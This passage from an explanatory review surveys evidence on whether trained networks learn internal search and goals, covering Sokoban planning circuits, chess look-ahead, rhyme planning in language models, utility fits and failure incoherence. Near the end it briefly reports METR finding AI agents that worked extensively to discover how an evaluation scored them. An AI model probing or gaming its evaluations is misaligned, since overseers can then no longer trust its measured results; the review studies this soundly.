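To check that the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information these channels carried over from earlier steps. This cut the success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. Editing the path channels directly changed the agent's next action as intended in 88.1% of cases. The researchers also multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, which keeps long paths stable. The agent then solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

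The account is incomplete. The researchers could not find a pattern in 21 of the channels. Erasing the non-path channels also caused a loss, though a smaller one, which shows that these channels do something useful. The researchers studied one network in detail but found the same kinds of channels and extension weights in four other networks.

### Whether the Sokoban agent searches

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search by their definition. They could not find a number in the network that represented how good a plan was, or several complete plans held at once. The benefit of thinking steps on a level was also unrelated to how many positions the search algorithm A* had to examine there. The circuit described in their 2025 paper does contain competing path segments, and it can discard bad segments and let stronger ones win. The paper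 calls this a planning-like algorithm and compares the way it erases dead ends to backtracking.

The agent therefore builds and repairs one plan out of competing pieces. This is only weakly search-like in Vendrov's sense, because the agent doesn't evaluate a long list of candidates. It fits Wentworth's broader sense better, because the same procedure produces a plan for almost any Sokoban level, though for no other kind of problem. It is also more than a set of heuristics, because the first move can depend on a conflict that appears only when the network extends a path to the far end of a corridor.

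The step that extends a path is itself a very simple heuristic. The network can do so much with it because it applies the same weights on every square, many times in a row. This reuse keeps the program short in the way the simplicity argument describes, but the architecture supplies the repetition, so training only had to find a rule that works when repeated.

Bush and colleagues have preliminary evidence that planning doesn't require such a helpful architecture. They found similar plans in a recurrent agent that runs through its layers only once per move, and in a network with 24 blocks of layers and no recurrence. In the non-recurrent network, the box plans became more accurate up to about the tenth block. By then, the network had found a workable plan in two of the four levels they show.

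### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search. The network can also play without the search by choosing the move it rates highest after a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer that processes the 64 squares of the board much as a language model processes words.

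The main method, activation patching, runs the network on the real position and on a slightly altered one, then copies the activations for one square from the second run into the first. If the network becomes much less likely to choose the right move, the activations for that square mattered. The squares where later moves in the best line would land mattered unusually often. Suppose the best line is a knight sacrifice, a forced capture and then checkmate by a rook. Replacing the activations for the square where the rook will land would make the network less likely to sacrifice the knight.

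Jenner and colleagues also found that some of the network's attention heads, which move information between squares, connect the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. These results come from selected positions, mostly puzzles with one clearly best line that are hard to judge without considering future moves. They show that the network can look ahead, but not how much of its play depends on doing so.

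*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer sequences of moves. The same network can process information about the board up to seven moves ahead, and there is evidence that it considers more than one sequence. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In some puzzles, the correct answer appears partway through the network but is missing from its final output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether the look-ahead had failed, and concluded that learned preferences had overridden it instead. For instance, a winning sacrifice might look bad by most of the patterns that a chess network has learned.

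Leela's network combines heuristics with look-ahead. Cruz found evidence that it looks ahead along several lines of play, which is closer to a search, but nobody has yet identified a step that scores those lines and picks one.

### Strong chess without a search program

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and co-authors trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict how Stockfish, a leading chess program that relies on search, rates the legal moves in a position. The training data came from ten million games and contained about 15 billion examples. The transformer reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster strength.

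"Without search" here means that no search program runs during play. A small program uses the network to rate every legal move and plays the one rated highest. The program compares these moves but looks only one move ahead. The network may still look further ahead inside a single pass, as Leela's does.

The result is a clear case of what Millidge calls amortization, since the searches Stockfish ran to prepare the data replace a search during play. Programs that searched during play still rated higher in the paper's tournament. But the result shows that a network can learn much of what a search would find, so a task that seems to need search may not require a network to do one.

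How well a network can do without search depends on the task. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) used a search to solve training puzzles and trained a network on the results to estimate the value of each action. In Blocksworld, a task about rearranging stacks of blocks, the network trained on problems with fewer than 30 blocks and then solved problems with 488 blocks without any search. Blocksworld has an easy general strategy: put every block on the table, then rebuild the stacks from the bottom. For Sokoban, Aichmüller and colleagues consider a nearly perfect compact policy hard or impossible to learn, and search remains useful there even with good heuristics. This suggests that an internal search is most likely to develop on tasks without an easy general strategy.

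### Search on graphs

Finding a route on a graph, a set of points joined by arrows, tests search almost in isolation, because knowledge of chess or of a board's layout can't help. Researchers can also generate unlimited examples. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Abulhair Saparov and co-authors trained small transformers to find the next step on a path to a given point.

With carefully chosen training data, the transformers did learn. The researchers traced the computation and found that the network works on all the points in parallel. For each point, it keeps a set of points reachable from it, and each layer combines these sets. The distance covered can double with each layer, as in the shortcuts for automata.

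But the transformers had more difficulty learning the task as the graphs grew, and neither adding weights nor letting a model write out its search step by step solved the problem. Saparov and co-authors concluded that making models larger probably won't be enough to make them search reliably. Their networks were small and trained only on graphs, so the conclusion is an extrapolation, but it is a useful warning about what training can reach.

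Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, give a precise account of what fits. They study depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the target or a dead end, then goes back to the last point with an unexplored branch. The transformer writes down one point at a time, and what it has written serves as its memory of where it has been. They prove that two layers are enough for this, and that a transformer with k layers, for k of at least 3, can also look ahead within each pass by

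1 + 2^(k−3)

steps before it chooses a branch. Three layers give a look-ahead of 2, six give 9 and ten give 129. The growth comes from the same doubling that Saparov and co-authors observed in trained networks.

For more than two layers, Ma and Sojoudi's theorem shows what suitable weights can do, and the proof constructs those weights by hand. Their proof that training finds a depth-first search covers only two-layer transformers, and it assumes an idealized form of gradient descent and specially arranged training data. A longer look-ahead also doesn't guarantee a shorter search in the worst case. The theorem answers part of the objection from limited running time by showing that a few layers can perform a useful amount of look-ahead, but it leaves open whether ordinary training would produce it.

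### Bags of heuristics

Other networks contain many separate rules even when a short general procedure exists. In 2022 Kenneth Li and co-authors trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from random games of Othello, a board game in which players capture their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. The transformer learned to predict legal moves without being shown a board. Probes could still read the state of the board from its activations, and editing that state in the activations changed its predictions to match.

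A short program can compute the board by replaying the moves and flipping the captured discs. In the forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), jylin04 and co-authors report that the network instead appears to work out the board from many independent rules, each for a small part of it. One simple rule is that if A4 has just been played and B4 doesn't appear earlier in the list of moves, B4 is empty. The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a general algorithm, but thought it unlikely.

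In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and co-authors reached a similar conclusion about mental arithmetic in several large language models. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as an answer in a certain range, and raise the probability of matching answers. For 47 + 36, some neurons might raise the probability of answers between 80 and 90, and others that of answers ending in 3. Only 83 satisfies both. Together, many such neurons explained most of the models' accuracy. The researchers found no sign of the column-by-column method that children learn at school.

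These findings count against the idea that training reliably finds the shortest program. They are weaker evidence about search, because neither task requires planning. Othello-GPT only had to predict legal moves, not to win. The schoolbook and replay methods also take many steps in sequence, which requires more layers than rules that all apply at once. A limit on running time would therefore favour the rules too. Results also differ across arithmetic tasks. Small networks trained only on modular addition can learn a single trigonometric method, whereas sums are only a small part of what a language model learns to predict.

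### Conditions for search, and the place of the goal

The clearest planning appeared in a recurrent network trained on many varied levels of a task where early mistakes are fatal. Variety matters because it rules out memorizing. The Sokoban agents trained on about 900,000 levels, and the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million weights, or fewer than one and a half per level, which is too few to store a separate list of moves for each. The graph experiments also depended on the right training data. Recurrence seems to help but not to be essential, since Leela's transformer and the non-recurrent Sokoban network show some look-ahead without it.

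No study has varied recurrence, task and diversity separately to see which produces planning. Researchers examined the Sokoban agent because its behaviour already looked like planning, so these cases show that training can produce an internal planner, but not how often it does.

Even a complete account of how a network plans may not reveal a separate goal. In the Sokoban circuit, the goal of getting boxes onto targets is built into the weights that start a path at every target and connect it to a box, rather than represented as a score that the planner uses. The agent still connects boxes to targets when there is no player to push them, as expected of a fixed routine. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires an explicit objective, so the agent is at best a borderline case. Replacing one stored item would not be enough to give it a different goal.

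In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and co-authors examined one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. They identified eleven channels that track the cheese's location, and by editing these they could partly steer the agent toward a place of their choosing. They could thus read and change the target's location inside the network, but they had not shown that the network plans a route to it. The agent also pursued more than one goal, depending on the context, and stored its information about the cheese redundantly in several places.

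## Evidence from language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one pass through the network, with all the text so far as input. The model can plan within a pass, in activations that users don't see, or by writing out its reasoning and using that text in later passes. A single pass is short and has no loops, while written reasoning can run to many thousands of tokens, so the case for search is quite different for the two kinds of planning.

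### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, often picks the rhyme for the second line of a couplet before writing the line. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model that uses 30 million "features" in place of its ordinary neurons. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many correspond to a recognizable concept, such as a word or a rhyming sound. The researchers used the copy to identify which features seemed to promote which others, then tested these connections by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

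In the main example, the first line ends in "grab it" and the model's second line ends in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like" earlier in the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the middle of the line to fit.

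They also suppressed both words and strengthened "green", which doesn't rhyme, at one position in the text at a time. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

This is good evidence of a plan that the model acts on, at least in the poems where it appears. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at, and they say their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try. The model also had two candidate endings active at once, which is a little like a search. But nobody has identified a step that tries both endings and scores the resulting lines. As in the Sokoban network, the model may simply use the stronger candidate.

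### Replications on open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's weights, so several groups repeated the experiment on models with public weights. They disagree about how common such planning is, partly because they test for different things.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. First, something inside the model must cause it to produce a particular word or concept later, which they call forward planning. Second, the same thing must also shape the words in between so that they lead up to the target, which they call backward planning. A model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 would fail the second condition, even though a probe could predict its output far in advance.

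Researchers tested five sizes of Qwen-3, a family of open models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it names the job, so it must already represent "accountant" to choose correctly. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it. Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. In the middle-sized models, which often got the article wrong, multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, so these models already had part of the mechanism.

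Couplets gave a weaker result. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its normal rhyming rate of about 60%. To check for backward planning, they removed the last word from lines written with and without this intervention, and had the model finish both while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. It succeeded about equally often, so the words leading up to the rhyme had not helped much. These models seem to rely on a simpler method that doesn't require planning the line. Features that mark the approaching end of the second line cause the model to attend to the first line and pick up the sound it needs.

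In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that planning ahead for a rhyme is universal and starts at 1 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of many first lines with a target rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations for a new first line. In most models, this produced the target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes. The researchers then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and let the model complete what was left. It chose a word with the target rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the line had been leading to that rhyme.

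That conclusion depends on a low threshold, since any effect above chance counts. Most of the interventions were on the last word of the first line, where they worked in every model, but changing a model's representation of that word is close to changing the word itself. A model that looks up the rhyme only when the rhyming word is due would respond in the same way. The line break is a better place to test for a plan, because nothing there has to rhyme. Interventions there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, two of Google's open models.

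Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that a probe can mislead by detecting information that a model doesn't use. Their probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, and did so more accurately in larger models. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of cases (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which used the earlier rhyming word instead of the information at the line break.

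| Study | Model | Place of the intervention | Share of lines with the intended ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | 70% (a chosen word) |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 14B | End of first line | About 40% (a chosen rhyme) |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | Line break | Up to 63% (a chosen rhyme) |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B | Line break | Near zero |

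Results from still smaller models provide no evidence of planning across a line. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) inserted rhyme features into Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The probability of the inserted word reached 52% in Gemma's best case and 78% in a selected Llama example. Jacopin first presented this as a replication of the result on Claude. According to a July 2026 correction, however, the intervention works at the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, and has no effect at the line break. It therefore affects the choice of the next word when the rest of the line is already written.

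Hanna and Ameisen's claim that planning grows with scale fits the Qwen models they studied. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, since a 27-billion-parameter Gemma uses the line break and a 70-billion-parameter Llama does not. Scale also affects forward planning sooner than backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen consider planning several tokens ahead rare even in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, and they suspect that models learn it only after using up simpler ways to lower the loss. This is what we would expect if heuristics come first because each one helps by itself.

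The planning mechanisms are also separate. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and for couplets, and Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry a rhyme in Gemma2 9B do little when the model answers questions. The simplicity argument relies on the compactness of one procedure that serves many goals. A collection of small planners, each learned for its own task, saves much less program length.

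### Why written reasoning changes the argument

Limited running time was one of the main reasons to doubt that networks would learn to search. Vendrov's illustrative network had 50 sequential steps per pass. If the same network writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, it has 500,000 sequential steps and 10,000 times as much total computation. At 50 million operations per candidate, it could evaluate about a million candidates instead of 100.

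Writing out steps also gives the model a memory. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand et al., 2026), a survey, describes written steps as a way to keep track of intermediate results. Within a pass, a transformer's later layers can't send anything back to earlier ones, but a written token is fed into the first layer on the next pass, so the model can build on a finished result. Each token carries little information, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, though later passes can also read some of the activations that produced it.

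Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that more running time and the ability to store intermediate results would both favour learned optimizers. Written reasoning provides both, along with the loop that a single pass lacks, so a network that searches in writing can use the same weights for every step. It needs only one copy of "propose a move, judge it, go back if it fails", which restores much of the saving in program length. Vendrov accepted Wentworth's point about reusing a search on smaller problems, but only for recurrent networks. A model that reads its own reasoning is recurrent in the relevant sense.

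Reinforcement learning also changes which behaviors training strengthens. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of existing text, so its mistakes never enter the text it continues from. If it fails to plan for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", which makes the next prediction easy. A model that trains on its own output has to continue from "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that, for this reason, such training may put more pressure on a model to plan. Reward depends on the result, so training can also strengthen any line of reasoning that leads to a good answer, whether or not a person would have written it.

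None of this shows that the model searches, because it can also use extra steps to check a calculation, recall facts or repeat what it has already written. If it does search in its written reasoning, compactness may not be the reason. Pretraining data contain many examples of people weighing options, so reinforcement learning may only have to strengthen a pattern that the model has already learned to copy.

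### Search in reasoning traces

When a model writes out its search, researchers can read the candidates it considered. Chen, Li and colleagues did this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) for four-in-a-row, a game played on a four-by-nine board. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorized good play.

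The researchers held a tournament among 27 models. The full reasoning of 14 of them was visible, which gave 9,696 traces. Another language model turned each trace into a tree of the moves mentioned in it. The breadth of a tree is the number of first moves considered, and its depth is how many moves ahead it goes, counting both players' moves.

Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B played at two reasoning-effort settings, and the higher setting produced larger trees and more wins. The weights were the same at both settings, so the extra running time helped. The trees were shallow, with an average depth of 1.00 to 3.48 moves depending on the model. Earlier research put human players at four to six moves, but it inferred depth from the moves people played, so the comparison is rough. Breadth helped predict win rates, and depth added nothing detectable once breadth was included.

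They then asked how the models used their trees. A simple formula scored each position by counting features such as two or three pieces in a row. The full-tree rule values a first move by the positions at the ends of its branches, assuming that both sides play well after that move. The myopic rule uses only the position right after the move. The myopic rule predicted every model's moves better. In turns where the two rules disagreed and one of them predicted the move correctly, the myopic rule was correct 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. A third rule could give later positions any weight between these extremes, and the best-fitting weight was close to zero for every model.

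Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of three models' reasoning and let each model choose a move again. Deleting the concluding paragraphs changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows the results of deleting more.

| Also deleted | Moves changed in each of the three models |
|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Only the deeper look-ahead and other parts of that branch that don't assess its first step | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
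| Everything about the most discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |

The written reasoning therefore affects the decision, but mostly through the initial assessment of each move. This test may understate the effect of deeper analysis, because a paragraph about the first step may contain a verdict that the model reached using that analysis, and deleting the analysis afterwards would not remove its influence. Such an influence is less likely given that the myopic rule fits better, but that result depends on a simple scoring formula that may misjudge deep positions.

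The study is evidence against deep look-ahead more than against search. A model that lists several moves, judges each and plays the best one is searching in Vendrov's sense, and breadth predicts success, which suggests that comparing moves is useful. The researchers point out that ignoring later positions may even be sensible for a model that often gets them wrong. The result covers one game and excludes the commercial models that show only summaries of their reasoning. It also covers only what the models wrote down, and a judgement that looks shallow in writing could involve some look-ahead within a forward pass.

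### Good moves without signs of strategy

Nagar and Tan (October 2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to find the best move in tic-tac-toe, and tracked the models' internals during training. The reward depended partly on whether the move matched one that an exhaustive search of the game had found.

The trained models found a best move in 27% to 76% of positions. Before training, they did so in 0.4% to 8.0%, even when the researchers forced them to answer in the required format. In positions with at least five legal moves, the strongest model scored 63.6%, against 39.2% for random legal moves, so it had learned something about the game.

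The model's knowledge was less general than these scores suggest. Accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in words. When the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the model chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. A program that searched possible continuations would find equally good moves in each version, although it might break ties differently.

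Nagar and Tan also measured how clearly the model's activations separated positions by different properties. In the middle layer where the change was clearest, the score for the stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330 during training. The score for the strategic situation, such as having to block the opponent, rose from 82 to 194, and the score for symmetry stayed very low. They conclude that reinforcement learning made the model better at using facts already explicit in the prompt, such as whose turn it is and how full the board is, but did not give it a strategy.

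This reading is plausible, and it is a useful warning against inferring search from good moves. But the scores show which properties dominate a simplified picture of the activations, and a property can guide a decision without dominating it. The paper reports that training neither added nor removed information about these concepts, and that the decision takes shape in later layers. Both sides would also predict heuristics in tic-tac-toe, which Hubinger and colleagues gave as an example of a task too simple to favour an optimizer.

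### Preferences that fit a utility function

The simplicity argument also requires the model to have a goal. For their 2025 paper *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and co-authors looked for one by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives. They then used these choices to fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

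People and models don't always give the same answer twice, so the method treats each utility as a range with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When a model's choices are inconsistent, for example when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of utilities fits them well.

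Mazeika and co-authors found that the fit improved and such cycles became rarer as models became larger and more capable. They could also predict the fitted utilities from a model's activations with linear probes. They interpret these results as the emergence of value systems, some of them undesirable. For instance, GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued human lives differently depending on nationality.

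Coherent preferences can be described in far fewer bits than incoherent ones. A hundred outcomes form 4,950 pairs, so recording an arbitrary set of answers about which outcome in each pair is preferred takes 4,950 bits. A ranking of the hundred takes about 525 bits and answers every pair. But this concerns only the answers, and the program that produces them may not store a ranking or use one to choose actions. The probes don't show that it uses one either, since a model may not use the information a probe can decode.

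Critics question whether the preferences are stable enough to count as values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, also from 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences leading models express can change considerably with the format of the question. They use the result about nationality to show how much can depend on a test's design, such as whether the model must choose or may say it is indifferent. Forced choices can make a weak tendency look like a firm ranking. Averaging over many versions of a question reduces this problem but may produce a coherent ranking that the model doesn't follow in any particular conversation.

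### Whether models use their abilities for a goal

A model's stated preferences may be only weakly related to its actions. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and co-authors instead measured how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal given in the prompt.

The tasks involve blocks in a simulated world. To build a tall tower, a model may have to measure the blocks several times, because each measurement is noisy, then work out which to use and stack them. The researchers tested these skills separately and calculated how well the model should do if it used them fully. They measured goal-directedness as the model's improvement over random performance divided by the improvement its skills should allow. For example, if random play gives a tower 10 units high, the model's skills should allow 30, and it builds one of 25, its score is 15/20,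 or 0.75.

Everitt and co-authors scored language models on goal-directedness, which separates a model that can't do a task from one that can but doesn't fully use its abilities. An ordinary performance score doesn't distinguish the two. The models' goal-directedness scores were fairly consistent across tasks and differed from their performance scores. Encouragement in the prompt changed the goal-directedness scores only moderately. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, for example by gathering less information than they needed.

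A high score would not show that a model searches internally, because well-adapted heuristics could use its skills just as fully. The test also measures how reliably a model pursues a goal assigned by the user, whereas the worry behind the simplicity argument is about a goal that training has put into the weights.

### Less coherent failures

If training gave a model a goal of its own, one might expect its failures to point in a consistent direction. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper by Alexander Hägele and co-authors, tests how far they do. The researchers gave models the same task many times and split the average error into two parts,

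error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same in every attempt, and variance is the part that changes at random. Incoherence here means variance divided by total error. Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model answers 104 half the time and 116 the other half. Its average answer is 110, so the squared bias is 100. The variance is 36, so the incoherence is 36/(100 + 36), or about 26%.

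On all the tasks and leading models measured, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several of them the larger models' failures were more incoherent than those of smaller models.

In one experiment on learned optimizers, researchers trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a simple function. Larger transformers made smaller errors, but their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Even training a network explicitly to act as an optimizer doesn't quickly make it a consistent one.

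Hägele and co-authors conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is a reasonable extrapolation from the tasks they tested, but a model can have a goal and still be incoherent in their sense. An agent with a fixed goal and an unreliable map will fail in a different way each time. A model might also settle on an aim early in a long attempt, partly by chance, and pursue it consistently. Variance across attempts would then be high even though each attempt was coherent. Since incoherence is the share of error due to variance, it can also rise while both bias and variance fall.

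### Goals copied from text

The game-playing networks learned from reward alone, so any planning in them had to come from training on the game. Pretrained language models can also pick up planning from the human text they learn to predict. People who write text have fairly consistent preferences, choose rhymes in advance and describe how they weigh alternatives. A model that predicts their text well will reproduce some of this, and a larger model will probably reproduce it better. Imitation could therefore explain improvement with scale, as could a growing tendency to form compact goals.

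Cohen and Hutter's argument about imitators implies that a predictor can represent a person's goal without pursuing it. The goal may also belong to a character that the prompt elicits, in which case a different prompt would elicit a different goal. Mazeika's questions can't show whether a ranking belongs to the model or to the assistant it has learned to portray.

This explanation is less complete for models trained with reinforcement learning, which can strengthen behaviour that is rare in human text. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that had made extensive efforts to find out how an evaluation scored them. This behaviour could have come from an internal search or from learned heuristics for getting high scores.

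Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning helps to distinguish what it learned by copying text from what it learned through reward, and Nagar and Tan's experiment shows that researchers can follow the model's internals during that training. To separate the two more fully, they would have to train a comparable model on text without descriptions of planning. That would be expensive and perhaps impossible, because people's choices reflect their goals even when they don't write about those goals.
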